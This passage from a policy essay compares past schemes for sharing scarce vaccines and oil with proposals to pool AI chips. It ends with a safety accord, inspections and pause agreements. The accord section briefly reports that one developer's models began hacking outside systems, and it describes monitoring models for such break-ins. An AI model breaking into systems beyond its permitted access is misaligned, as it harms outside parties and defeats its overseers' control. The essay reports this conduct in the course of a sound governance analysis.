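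Stockpiles increase supply only temporarily, and members have to buy them before a shortage. Stockpiling also works only for products that keep for years and that most buyers can use.

### Paying for capacity and trading places

In March 2021, the economists Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues proposed changes to the vaccine market to address supply and sharing together. In *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (*Science*), they argued that governments should pay makers to build more production capacity, as well as buying doses. A maker can fill a contract for doses from its existing lines, after serving earlier customers, whereas a contract for capacity pays for a new line by a certain date.

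Suppose a factory makes 10 million doses a month and has orders for 120 million, so the last customer waits a year. If a rich government pays extra to move up, another customer moves down and the last dose still leaves after 12 months. If the government instead pays for a second production line of the same size, which opens after four months, the factory makes 40 million doses in the first four months and the remaining 80 million in the next four. The last customer then waits eight months instead of 12, without having paid for the new line.

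Castillo and colleagues estimated that enough new capacity to vaccinate another billion people a year would be worth between $576 and $989 per full course of vaccine, counting health and economic benefits. Governments were paying $6 to $40 a course. Manufacturers had little reason to build that much capacity on their own, because they could not charge close to what earlier vaccination was worth to society.

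The proposal's practical weakness was that if every vaccine maker is short of bags and filters, a new production line takes them from an old one and total output hardly changes. The economists therefore wanted governments to invest along the whole supply chain. Because that would have taken months, the money would have done the most good in the spring of 2020, when nobody knew which vaccine would work and many of the new lines would have gone to waste.

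Another proposal was an exchange where countries could trade vaccines and places in the queue. A country with few freezers might give up 1 million Pfizer doses due in March for 1.3 million AstraZeneca doses due in May. A country with a severe outbreak would gladly accept that trade to get doses sooner. Governments arranged the Israeli and British swaps one at a time, by telephone and through diplomats, while an exchange could have matched dozens of such trades.

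One objection to letting governments trade places in the vaccine queue is that poor ones would sell places their own nurses and old people needed. In the EU, the countries that gave up Pfizer doses to save money soon regretted it. Bulgaria and Latvia had no way to demand later doses in return, but under an exchange they might have had a claim on Denmark's or Germany's summer deliveries. Allowing trades only for other doses, not cash, would also reduce the risk. Vaccine makers would still have had to agree, since contracts such as the EU's with Pfizer restricted resale.

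### A reserved share in the Pandemic Agreement

WHO members spent more than three years negotiating a treaty for the next pandemic and adopted it in May 2025. In a committee vote the day before, 124 countries supported it, none opposed it and 11 abstained. The United States took no part and left the WHO in January 2026.

The treaty addresses scarcity through a bargain with drug companies. Countries that detect a dangerous virus would quickly share samples and genetic data. Companies that use them would sign contracts with the WHO and, in a pandemic, aim to set aside 20 per cent of their vaccines, medicines and tests as they are made. They would donate at least half of that share and offer the rest at affordable prices. The WHO would distribute these products according to need.

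At the rate vaccine factories had reached by late 2021, a fifth of output would have been about 300 million doses a month, nearly a third of what COVAX delivered in the whole year. The gain would have been larger in the first months, because a share of each batch as it leaves the factory does not depend on who signed a contract first or whose parliament has released the money. With a fixed share, the WHO also does not have to bid against rich governments, since every other buyer's order shrinks in the same proportion.

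An annex is to set out how the system works, including what the contracts must contain. The treaty cannot open for signature until the WHO's members adopt the annex, and 60 countries must then ratify the treaty before it takes effect. The members gave their negotiators until May 2026 to finish the annex. Bermudez and Machado, whose study appeared that August, call the treaty an important step but say that its controversial aspects still need regulation.

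The treaty may also be hard to enforce. A company could sign in good faith, and its government could then block its exports, as happened to the Serum Institute in 2021. The treaty encourages governments to keep emergency trade restrictions targeted and temporary, but it does not forbid them. It would work best with factories in many countries, so that no single government could stop most of the reserved share.

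### Features of the schemes that worked

The table leaves out queue trading through an exchange and the Pandemic Agreement, because neither has been through a shortage.

| Scheme | Did the strong stay in? | Did goods move in time? | Could anyone enforce it? | Did supply grow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU joint purchasing | Yes, and they could buy extra | Later than in Britain and the United States | Weakly against makers | Somewhat, through advance payments |
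| African Union pool | Yes | No | Only through South Africa's hold on the factory | Yes, but too late to be used |
| Revolving Fund | Yes for routine vaccines, no for COVID-19 | Yes for routine vaccines, no for COVID-19 | Partly, through national laws | Slowly, through regional producers |
| Dose swaps | Yes, both sides gained | Yes, within weeks | No, they relied on trust | No, but less went to waste |
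| Materials Conference | Yes, with private deals alongside | Yes, quarter by quarter | Only by each government at home | Little, through the conference itself |
| Oil sharing by formula | Yes, except France until 1992 | Never used | Untested | Not intended to |
| Joint oil stock releases | Yes | Yes | By peer pressure | Yes, for a while |

The schemes that kept their strong members required little of them at any one time or gave them something in return. Denmark could buy extra doses, Israel exchanged old vaccine for fresh, and oil importers sold their own stocks at a high price. The formula for sharing oil required much more of members, but it was never used, so it is unknown whether they would have honoured it.

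Physical possession mattered more than contracts. Governments could draw on oil in a member's own tanks, doses in a freezer and a factory in a friendly country when they wanted to. Private makers often failed to deliver the output they had promised, even to a buyer as large as the EU.

Having money and staff in place before the shortage also helped. The African Union lost months building what PAHO already had. But a standing pool also needs permission to buy in an emergency, since PAHO held its fund back despite having both money and staff.

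These cases don't prove that good design caused the successes. Most of the successes came in mild or short emergencies, or among allies, and every pool that tried to work through the worst months of the vaccine shortage failed. The EU came closest to an exception, because it kept all its members through the spring of 2021, when a few had far too little vaccine. Even then, its rich members agreed to correct the imbalance only once they could see their own supply arriving.

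## Whether such schemes could work for accelerators

COVAX lost the rich countries because they could do better by buying vaccines on their own. Accelerator buyers would have even more reason to stay out of such a scheme, since each gains when a rival runs short. Researchers and policy groups have proposed several ways around this problem. The main proposals differ in who pays, who waits longer for chips and who checks that members keep their commitments.

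### An alliance modelled on Gavi

Since 2000, Gavi has pooled money from governments and foundations to buy childhood vaccines for poor countries. ITS Rio's *Building a Global Alliance for Compute Power*, a draft from a Brazilian research institute, proposes the same structure for AI. Governments, technology companies and foundations would pledge money to a fund over several years. The alliance could raise money sooner by selling "compute bonds" backed by those pledges, as Gavi does with vaccine bonds. Recipient countries would pay a share that rose as their economies grew, and regional hubs would provide the computing power and train people to use it.

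The institute's director, Fabro Steibel, put the idea to a session of the Internet Governance Forum in June 2025. He described three working groups, one to manage the money, one to decide what to buy and one to decide how to share it, according to Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025). He said that Brazil has 1 per cent of the world's data centres and 0.2 per cent of its computing power.

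Bonds would help with the slow funding that held COVAX back in 2020, but they would not get the alliance a place in the queue for accelerators. Gavi's pooled orders worked for routine vaccines partly because they created a large, predictable market and drew in new manufacturers. Nvidia and TSMC already have more orders than they can fill, so another customer with cash would not make a new factory open any sooner, and supplying the alliance would make an existing buyer wait longer. OpenAI's speaker at the session, Ivy Lau-Schindewolf, said that the problem went beyond unequal access because "everyone needs more".

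Large buyers might accept that because the alliance would be small. Nvidia was reportedly asking Chinese buyers for $27,000 per H200, and at that price 10,000 of them would cost $270 million. OpenAI's site at Abilene was running ten times as many chips, of a newer type, at the end of 2025. The money promised so far is much less. Canada and Britain have committed $10 million to what they call an equal compute network, enough to rent about 285 H200s for a year at $4 an hour.

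The alliance would also need the US government's consent. Since November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced accelerators to Brazil, where the proposal originated. American officials might agree so that Brazilian customers don't turn to Chinese suppliers, but they could withdraw permission later.

Checking how recipients use their share would be easier than it was with vaccines, because a hub's operator can see who is running jobs, limit the size of those jobs and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. The operator would find it harder to tell what a job is for.

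### A coalition of democracies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a much larger scheme, a loose network in which the United States and its democratic partners would build AI infrastructure together. Canada would contribute hydroelectric power, northern Europe wind power and a cool climate, and Australia solar power. Norway's state pension fund, twice the size of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, could supply capital. Japan and the Netherlands already make chipmaking equipment that American companies depend on.

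Private companies would pay for most of the scheme. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments to speed up permits and grid connections rather than subsidise a lucrative industry. The United States would gain sites and electricity while its own grid is short of capacity and local opposition to data centres is growing. Its partners would gain investment and a say in how governments regulate AI.

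But the coalition would pool electrical power far more than chips. If Finland opens a data centre six months early, its accelerators come out of the same limited output, and another buyer waits. That buyer might be outside the coalition or a slower member such as Germany. If American cloud companies own the Finnish site, as they probably would, the order in which buyers get chips hardly changes. The United States could therefore join without giving up much, but its partners might get less than they hoped.

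Hosting gives a government some influence, because it can inspect, tax and regulate a data centre on its own soil. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that even a single-digit share of the world's compute would give a country real leverage if it could credibly take that share offline. This control is also a risk for the other members, as India showed when it used such control over vaccine factories in 2021. Spreading sites across many countries limits the damage that one government or an attack can do. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain.

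To improve safety, Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend joint research and common standards for transparency and incident reporting. A loose network would have few ways to punish a member that ignored the standards.

They also argue that a clear democratic lead would itself make AI safer, because a tight race pushes democracies to cut corners on safety. They put China's output of AI chips at 1 to 4 per cent of America's in 2025, well below the tenth that Patel cited to Huang, so the hardware lead is already wide. But the closest rivals of OpenAI and Anthropic are each other and Google. A coalition would leave those companies as close together as before, and the race models suggest that such closeness makes the leader careless.

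### Public computing for researchers

The United States already runs a small pool, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). It gives researchers computing time, some funded by taxpayers and some donated by companies. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and security, NAIRR meets only a fraction of the demand. Lawfare cites a CNAS calculation that the private sector invests about $23,000 in AI for every dollar the government allocates to NAIRR. The $30 million that Congress approved would rent roughly 860 H200s for a year.

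Donors rarely give up a place in the queue for chips. They lend time on chips they already have, and in return they get goodwill and perhaps future employees who know their systems. But donors choose how much to give, and a company that is tightening limits on paying customers has a reason to give less. COVAX had the same problem with donated vaccine doses.

A levy would be firmer. One per cent of the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 would have been worth $89 million, about three times NAIRR's allocation. Companies would object, but a levy on all of them in proportion to their compute would leave their relative positions roughly unchanged. The government could easily check compliance, because researchers would notice if they did not receive the promised computing hours.

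Congress's funding record is not encouraging. The National Security Commission on AI called for $32 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research by the 2026 fiscal year, and Lawfare puts the actual figure at about a tenth of that. More public compute would help outside researchers test and study models, but it would do little to slow a race between companies that have thousands of times more to spend.

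### Chips in return for safety commitments

A more ambitious idea is to make safety a condition of chip supply. A chipmaker, or a government with power over one, would offer a developer accelerators or an earlier delivery date. In return, the developer would accept terms such as a minimum period of testing, a fixed share of compute for safety work and visits from inspectors. A developer that broke the terms would lose its next delivery. No fund would have to pay for this, since developers would still buy their own chips, and those that refused the terms would lose their places in the delivery queue to those that accepted.

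The argument has four premises: access to chips is worth more to the developer than the speed it gives up, the supplier can refuse a buyer, someone can detect a breach, and no other supplier will sell to a refused buyer.

Suppose the bargain brings a developer the chips for a 100-megawatt data centre three months early, and in return the developer holds back its next model for eight weeks of tests. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a three-month delay costs such a site about $178 million over its life, a figure used here as the value of early delivery. At the $30 billion a year that Anthropic was earning in April 2026, eight weeks of sales come to $4.6 billion. The developer would gain from the bargain if the later release cost it less than about 4 per cent of those sales, or nearly 40 per cent if the bargain covered ten such sites.

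The first premise looks sound for a developer that is short of chips and thinks in terms of sales. It fails for one that believes eight weeks could decide who controls the whole market, because no delivery date would make up for losing it. It is also weak for Google, which holds roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power and designs its own accelerators. But Google depends on TSMC for manufacturing, so a bargain that included TSMC would affect it, while one with Nvidia alone would not.

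Nvidia currently loses unusually little by refusing a careless developer, because it can sell the same chips to the next company in line. In a glut it would lose the sale, so the second premise depends on the shortage lasting. Nvidia's willingness to refuse buyers is more doubtful than its ability. It is an investor in OpenAI, it prefers not to pick winners among developers, and a customer it refused would have more reason to switch permanently to a rival's chips.

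The American government's legal power to refuse exports gives it leverage over a data centre in Malaysia but very little over one in Texas. Most frontier developers are American and buy their chips at home. In 2020 and 2021 the government used the Defense Production Act to put favoured vaccine makers' orders first. It might try something similar with chips, though it is uncertain whether the law would allow conditions about safety testing.

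Whether a breach could be detected depends on what was promised. An inspector inside the company could check the dates and records of a testing period. A promise to devote a fixed share of compute to safety is much harder to verify, because counting a developer's chips does not show how they are used.

The penalty would take effect slowly, because a developer keeps the chips it already has. But if its rivals double their compute every six months, a developer that starts level with them and is cut off for a year ends up with a quarter as much compute as each of them. In the race model of Jensen and colleagues, with the same returns to compute as in their earlier example, it would then win one race in three against a single such rival. This is a serious loss, though a desperate company might still accept those odds.

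The last premise holds for the manufacture of chips and memory, but not for the sale or rental of accelerators. A developer that Nvidia refused could try AMD, Amazon or Google, or rent from SpaceX, which already rents to its competitors. Those companies would all have to apply the same terms, and they have little reason to. Almost all of them, however, need TSMC's factories and memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. A condition set at that level would be hard to escape, but it would need the agreement of Taiwan and South Korea as well as the United States.

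China is the remaining alternative supplier, and its low output protects such a scheme for now. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect China's chip output to be only 1 to 2 per cent of America's in 2026. A lasting refusal to sell would help Chinese chipmakers expand, so this protection would probably weaken over the years.

Together, the premises fit a mid-sized developer that rents its compute and cannot get enough, but they fit the largest American companies poorly. Those companies' systems are the most likely to be dangerous first. A supplier acting alone could make its smaller customers more careful without changing how the leading companies behave.

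### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Five leading developers and their main chip supplier have already signed a common safety commitment. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

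The accord described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of control. A company should monitor its models during training and use, including for signs that they might help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or break into other systems themselves. An internal team should check that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator should make its own assessment. An independent board committee should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

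The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that companies should police themselves, though the text leaves room for later laws. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start". Basu also notes that, on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, internal controls can produce warnings as intended without changing what a company does, so the outside auditor and the board committee are the safeguards to watch.

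A White House task force met the six companies on 3 December, according to The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). The companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). The first auditors may therefore start work before the companies have settled the standards for the audits.

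The accord does not make chip sales conditional on safety. All four of its layers concern a company's own models, so Nvidia can keep its commitments and still sell to a developer that has no auditor. Amazon and AMD, which also design accelerators, did not sign, and neither did TSMC. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that Trump also supported building more data centres, but he did not attach the safety terms to that support.

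The accord's audits could still supply a missing part of the bargain. Nvidia might ask to see a recent outside assessment before accepting a large order, much as a lender asks for audited accounts. Nvidia would need access to the auditor's findings, but under the accord they go to the audited company's own board. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the requirement that each company "partner with" an independent auditor. A supplier relying on such a report would want to know who chose the auditor, who paid and what the auditor was allowed to see.

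### Why growing compute limits a pause

Governments could go further and agree to stop developing more capable systems for a time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows why such an agreement might become harder to keep each month, even if both sides honour it.

In Gan's model a leading country is six months ahead of a follower. About 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from learning what the leader has already done, and the rest from its own research. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. If both countries pause and allow inspections, their systems stay as they are, but the number of chips they own keeps growing, with compute doubling every six months. A follower that starts cheating a year into the pause therefore catches up in 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years catches up in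 5.7.

The leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own programme within that time. To work out how reliable inspections must be, Gan gives each outcome a value. A country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats without being caught in time, and 1.0 if the agreement collapses into a race. If the chance of being caught in time is p, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average. That is less than 2.5 once p passes about 32 per cent, so inspectors need roughly a one-in-three chance of catching a cheat in time.

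As the time available shrinks, inspectors have to work harder to keep the same chance of discovery. In Gan's example, neither country will pay for inspections with a discovery rate above 0.056 per month, because beyond that they cost more than the agreement is worth.

| Months into the pause | Time for a cheating follower to catch up | Monthly discovery rate needed | Would both countries pay for it? |
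|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.044 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. If inspections cost half as much, it lasts until month 31.8, and if they cost twice as much, it never begins. If the two countries also commit to matching safety research and let inspectors verify it, the agreement becomes more valuable to both and lasts until month 25.5. All of these periods are well short of the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project has proposed for the United States and China.

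The dates depend on values that Gan chose for illustration. Gan also assumes that a temporary lead is decisive in itself, perhaps because a country could use it for military advantage. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the leader during a 36-month pause, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first after restarting. If only that milestone matters, the follower gains much less by cheating. The mechanism is more believable than any of the dates, because a growing stock of chips does make a secret programme faster.

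Limits on chip supply can support restraint agreements in a way that developers' own promises cannot. With compute doubling every three months, Gan's agreement lasts only until month 10.9. If the two countries also limited new chip deliveries, catch-up time would shrink more slowly, and if neither added any compute, it would not shrink at all. A shortage that slowed compute growth in both countries should therefore make the agreement last longer, even if no one negotiated the slowdown.

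Gan's results also bear on what a supplier should ask for. Suppose American developers slow down whenever they would exceed a ceiling on risk, while a foreign follower keeps racing. The leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe falls from 75 to 65 per cent, but the combined chance for both countries rises from 80 to 97 per cent. This is because the ceiling slows the leader most in the late, dangerous stage, where the follower draws level. Spending a steady 5 per cent of compute on capability research and 25 per cent on safety lowers the combined risk to 41 per cent. In a one-sided bargain, a supplier would therefore do better to ask for a steady share of compute for safety than for a limit that takes effect mainly in the late stage, though that share is hard to verify.

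### Spreading capability and arming rivals

Critics of pooling can object that giving more compute to more people increases the number who could build something dangerous. Pooling also looks risky in the race model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, where spreading a fixed supply of compute over more developers makes the race worse.

Even a small pool for poorer countries could be large enough to matter, though supporters can argue otherwise. Ten thousand H200s running at a third of full speed would do 10²⁶ calculations in about six months, which is more than Anthropic used to train most of its 2026 Claude models. A hub would lack Anthropic's methods and years of experiments, but it would be imprudent to count on that gap lasting, because methods spread.

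Limiting the size of each job is a better answer. If no user could have more than a tenth of the hub's chips, the same calculation would take nearly five years. The operator can enforce this directly if it also watches for several accounts working together. Users could still run smaller jobs to adapt an existing model for harmful purposes, but people who want to do that can already rent chips commercially, and a hub that checked its users would not make it much easier.

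The objection about rivals is harder to answer. In Gan's model, a follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, compared with 12 in the main example, and at the baseline cost of inspections no agreement between the two countries is worth starting. A pool that gave China and the United States equal shares could therefore leave each without enough time to respond to a breach by the other.

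Excluding rivals, as the coalition of democracies does, avoids that danger. But an excluded country has promised nothing about safety and has a strong incentive to build its own supply of accelerators, as China is doing.

A compromise between the two is to begin inspections before sharing. In Gan's model, halving the baseline cost of inspections allows an agreement to begin even between countries with equal compute. Sharing could then start with chips in data centres that both sides inspect, where neither could move them into a secret programme without the other noticing. But both governments would have to let foreigners into their most sensitive sites, and they might refuse for security reasons that the model leaves out.

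Withholding chips may also do less than its supporters expect. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which Gan uses to represent limits on hardware, adds 1.3 months to the time it takes to catch up, while halving the rate at which it learns from the leader adds 2.9 months. On those figures, a government worried about arming a rival would gain more from helping its developers protect their methods than from restricting chips this much, and no one would have to give up a place in the queue for chips.
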